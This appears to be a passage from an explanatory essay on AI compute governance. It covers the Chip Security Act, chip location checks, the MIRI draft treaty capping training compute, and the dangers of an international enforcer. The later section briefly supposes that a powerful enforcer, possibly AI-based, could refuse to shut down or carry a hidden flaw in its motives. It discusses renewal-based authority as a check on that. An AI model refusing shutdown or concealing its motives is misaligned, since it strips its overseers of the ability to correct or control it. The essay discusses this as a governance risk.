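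Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to carry or undergo some kind of location check. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the House's annual defence bill included the act, but Congress had not yet passed it.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that signals from several places could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says that developers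 have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said in an interview that Nvidia had privately told him it could track its chips. Nvidia did not comment.

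The act may also accept weaker checks, such as inspections or statements from the company. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March calls only for "periodic" inspections. If a data centre knows when inspectors are coming, it can move the evidence first. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors already make surprise visits for the same reason. Whistleblowers could also help, and in May the Senate voted for a programme to encourage them to report chip smuggling (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*).

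Even a perfect location check would not reveal what a chip was doing. A chip in an approved building could help a customer on another continent design weapons. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate version, indicates that the government would have to study "workload verification" (checking what a chip is used for) but would not have to require it at first. As of late 2026, the United States is therefore much closer to tracking where chips are than to policing their use.

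Stronger controls are possible in principle. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless their supplier regularly renews a licence, that connect only to approved chips, or that can run existing AI models but not train new ones. Such features could make the buyer less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that even location checks could give attackers a way in. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between monitoring and security in weapons inspections.

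*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, presents a draft treaty that would go much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would let people keep using today's AI but ban the training of much more powerful systems. It would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those of more than 10^22. To prevent people from evading these limits with unmonitored chips, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips, running at about half their top speed, would take roughly four years to reach the forbidden level.

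At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the monitored chips. The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let people train a more capable AI with the same number of calculations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan could leak sensitive information and help authoritarian governments, but they think racing to build superintelligence would be worse.

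Chips are unusually easy to control because very few companies can make the best ones. A government that wanted to restrict how people used asteroids or sunlight would have no such supplier to work through. Its best chance might be to control a scarce component before owners learned to make their own.

### An enforcer that could take power

The more uses an enforcer can police, the more dangerous it is. An institution that could see into every factory and overpower any owner could also take everything for itself. Moorhouse notes that if a world police force were strong enough to be credible, capturing it would become "the highest-stakes game in town". He hopes AI would help, because the two countries could design the enforcer together and verify that nobody had tampered with its motives. That would require much better methods for checking an AI's motives than anyone has today.

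An enforcer could also fix today's values permanently, even if nobody took control of it. People have often corrected bad laws partly by breaking them. Enslaved Americans escaped to the North, and others broke the law to help them. An enforcer that caught every fugitive would have made slavery much harder to end.

Restricting the enforcer to a few narrow prohibitions would leave owners free to do almost anything else. This restriction is probably the most important safeguard against fixing values, because an enforcer that stops only mass killing and torture has little control over how people live. But even a narrow ban may need very broad surveillance. If any factory could build a forbidden weapon, the enforcer would have to look inside every factory, and whoever controlled the enforcer could use that knowledge for other purposes. AI inspectors that report only breaches would reduce this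 danger, if people could trust them.

An expiry date would limit how long a mistake could last. However, an enforcer strong enough to restrain two great powers could refuse to shut down. The countries could build it to stop working unless both regularly renewed its authority, like a chip with a licence that expires. Either country could then disable it by letting its authority lapse, perhaps shortly before an attack. Each would have to keep enough force of its own to survive such an attack.

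Dividing control of the enforcer would make it harder to capture. Suppose three bodies share control, and each independently has a 10% chance of being captured.

| Who must agree before the enforcer acts | Chance that captors can use it | Chance that captors can block it |
|---|---|---|
| A single controller | 10% | 10% |
| All three bodies | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three bodies to agree gives the best protection against a seizure of power, but it makes the enforcer easy to paralyse. Requiring only two to agree is better if both failures would be equally bad. The figures are too optimistic if the bodies use the same AI system, since one hidden flaw could then compromise all of them. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests giving many groups access to powerful AI tools for verification and decision-making so that none gains a dangerous advantage.

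The case for an enforcer also depends on what would happen without one. If one country would otherwise take everything, it could impose its values as permanently as an enforcer could, with no second government to object. MIRI's research agenda rates the risk of bad values becoming permanent as medium under an international halt to AI development and high if the United States races for control of AI. These are judgements by an organisation that favours a halt, but the comparison is reasonable. An enforcer is much harder to justify where two powers could coexist without one.
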